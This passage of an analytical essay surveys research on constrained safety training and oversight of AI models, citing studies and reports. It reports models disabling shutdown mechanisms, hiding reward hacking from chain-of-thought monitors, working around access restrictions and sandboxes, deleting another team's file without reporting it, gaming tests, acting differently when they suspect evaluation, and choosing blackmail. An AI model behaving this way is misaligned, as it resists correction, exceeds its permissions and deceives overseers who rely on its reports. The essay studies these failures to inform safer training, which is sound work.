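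Other methods change the constraint itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two such methods by Chittepu and colleagues. One of them, HC-RLHF (2025), requires the policy to meet its safety limit with high confidence, instead of relying on an average from a limited sample.

RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a model can have a low average cost and still give a few very harmful answers. Constraining the average is especially weak if the cost model can give negative scores to very harmless answers, since nine answers at −1 would cancel out one at +9.

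Two more successors apply the trade-off in other ways. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the preference data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes LARA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

All of these methods take their costs from judgments about harmful answers. The cost c(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on whether a log is still running or a supervisor can still stop the model. Suppose a model working as an agent on a company's computers switches off the log that its supervisors read. The command doesn't resemble the harmful text in the training labels, so the cost model would probably score it close to zero.

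A developer could run the same algorithm with different labels by asking raters to mark transcripts in which an agent interfered with its monitors. The learned cost would then cover the kinds of interference that the raters recognised, plus whatever the network generalised from them.

### A penalty on the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts fell by accident on this written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, often called reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

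| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that are typical of shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, apparently in fewer words, and the 61% figure on its own overstates the loss of openness. But a monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a 10% fall while the total rose by a quarter.

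This is substitution inside an oversight channel. The written reasoning belongs to the channel's information, like the drone's camera images. An open shortcut lost reward and a silent one didn't, so training moved the model from one towards the other. In the notation used for the drone's radio link,

measured cost = shortcuts × [the reasoning mentions them]

The drone could hide its violations only by cutting the link, which took effort and left a broken link that someone could find. The language model only had to leave something out, and a cost function can't easily count omissions.

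Training makes whatever scored well more likely, and reasoning without certain words scored well. This can explain the result without assuming that the model planned to deceive anyone.

The evidence comes from one small run, which was not part of any production model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, and there talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That makes the accidental penalty the most likely cause. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

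OpenAI had already studied the same kind of penalty on purpose. *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning) found that a monitor that reads this reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only the model's actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could monitor a stronger one this way. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with enough training pressure the models learned to hide their intent, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He says developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

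The rule is hard to follow in constrained learning, which needs a measured cost to train on. If the most accurate detector of interference is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, using it as the cost may gradually make it worse at detecting interference. The multiplier wouldn't correct this, because it responds only to the measured cost. A developer can avoid the problem by calculating the cost from actions alone and keeping the reasoning monitor for review, but then the model is trained on the less accurate detector.

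Reviewing a model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable for other reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors rely on to catch misbehaviour are weakening.

### Models that people try to switch off

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tests whether language models let people shut them down while they work on a simple task. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism in their environment to finish the task, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some cases, models disabled it up to 97% of the time.

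That figure is a maximum, not a typical rate. A later version of the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The rate of resistance varied substantially between models and with the wording of the instructions.

Critics replied that the instructions were ambiguous, as Barry (2025) notes in *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*. A model told both to complete a task and to allow a shutdown has to disobey one instruction if the shutdown comes before the task is finished. If it isn't clear which instruction takes priority, the model may carry on because it misread them rather than because it is resisting shutdown.

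Palisade therefore tried much stricter wording. One prompt required the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and gave this rule priority over every other instruction. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that resistance fell but often didn't disappear. Thorstad cites a follow-up in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. The results are compatible because the models and the wording differed. Ambiguity probably explains a good part of the resistance, but not all of it in every model.

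Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it is inconvenient for developers, who would naturally put a standing rule about shutdown in the system prompt. The difference could be another effect of conflicting orders, if a model gives more weight to the message that contains its task.

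Resistance also rose when the prompt included a statement that the model would never run again. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade's engineers think a drive to complete the assigned task is a more likely cause than the survival drive some readers inferred. That would fit the models' training, since policy-gradient methods can reinforce behaviour that avoids interruptions that would reduce reward.

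The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model resists being stopped because its work is unfinished, a developer could score a stopped run as though the model had finished it, which is the compensation idea described earlier. That would do little if the model learned to resist by imitating stories about machines that fear being switched off.

These tests measure how well a trained model follows a written prohibition when it conflicts with finishing a task. The rule against interfering with the shutdown is a sentence in the prompt, and the model loses no reward for breaking it during the test.

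### Restrictions in the way of a task

Shutdown blocks every route to finishing a task, but restrictions more often block one route and leave others open. Several reports from 2026 describe what models did in such cases.

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which groups the actions of Claude models into four categories: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting round limits in a tool for fetching web pages. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

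The cases involving data and web pages most closely resemble the drone's switch from one act to another. A restriction blocked the direct route to some information, and the model got the information another way. A limit on fetching web pages isn't necessarily an oversight channel. It is one if its purpose is to keep the agent where people can see what it does, but developers often use the same restriction for security, cost and supervision at once.

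Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened in security tests from the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of a model knowingly crossing a boundary, but better evidence that a boundary that exists only in the instructions gives no protection when the instructions are wrong.

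The four incidents also show how hard it is to measure such behaviour. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. A wider search then started from about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to do anything similar, so the tiny rate of incidents is weak evidence of how models behave when they do have the opportunity.

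The same problem applies to Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.1. Monitoring found unwanted actions, some of them with checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which could still mean almost 100 per million. The actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The rate includes only actions that the monitoring detected, which limits its use for judging whether models avoid monitoring.

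Blocking the honest route entirely can lead to more extreme behaviour. AISI describes a security test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and went as far as acting outside AISI's own systems and setting off a security alert, though it did no damage. The drone table does not cover this case, because obeying always earned the drone something. When the honest route earns nothing, even a heavily penalised substitute can be the best option left. Developers can reduce this incentive by letting a model report that a task is impossible and rewarding correct reports.

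Cheating rates also vary widely between models. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Those percentages would fit 2 and 157 cheating runs out of 250, so the differences among the best models may be noise, although the gap between Astra and Flash is too large for that.

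The test counts tampering with the scorer and crossing forbidden boundaries as cheating. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That worry is reasonable, but a low cheating score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model could do well in these scenarios because its developers trained it on similar ones.

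### How much can training reduce this?

Successive Claude models provide the clearest evidence that training can help. Anthropic placed them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep an agent away from everything else, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security (2026) gives the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*:

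| Model | Scenarios with outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is evidence against the view that capable models will always find and take the next open route. Arbital's story of the AI and the drugs predicts that a more capable system will discover more substitutes, but the newer model, Mythos 5.2, had the lower rate. However, the table covers only one kind of boundary and can't show which change in training caused the drop. A developer who had trained against this behaviour would want to know whether other workarounds had become more common.

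Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models adjust their behaviour when they detect a test, and so appear less dangerous than they are.

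Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and always stays inside the sandbox in those. An overall escape rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 31% in the other scenarios, not far below the old model's 39%. Nothing establishes that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, but the overall rate can't rule it out. The rate among scenarios that the model treated as real would be more useful, although there would be very few of these if it suspected a test in 96% of scenarios.

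Anthropic also says that newer Claude models no longer choose blackmail, as earlier ones sometimes did in tests, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If that is right, the behaviour did not arise from blackmail raising a reward, and a calculation of incentives like the drone's would not have predicted it.

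None of these results tests a CMDP. Developers mostly didn't train these models under a formal constraint on interference. For example, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, as an especially effective stage for changing how safely Google's Gemini behaves. The Gemini training accident comes closest to the constrained setting because a penalty changed what the model reported, but that penalty was unintentional and had no budget. The shutdown tests and the workarounds show that language models can exhibit the pattern, but not that a constrained algorithm failed to prevent it.

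For a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and give only one of them a limit on one kind of interference, such as disabling a monitor. They would then count every other kind of interference in both copies, using records that neither copy could alter. If the constrained copy disabled fewer monitors but hid more from them, the constraint would have caused the substitution.
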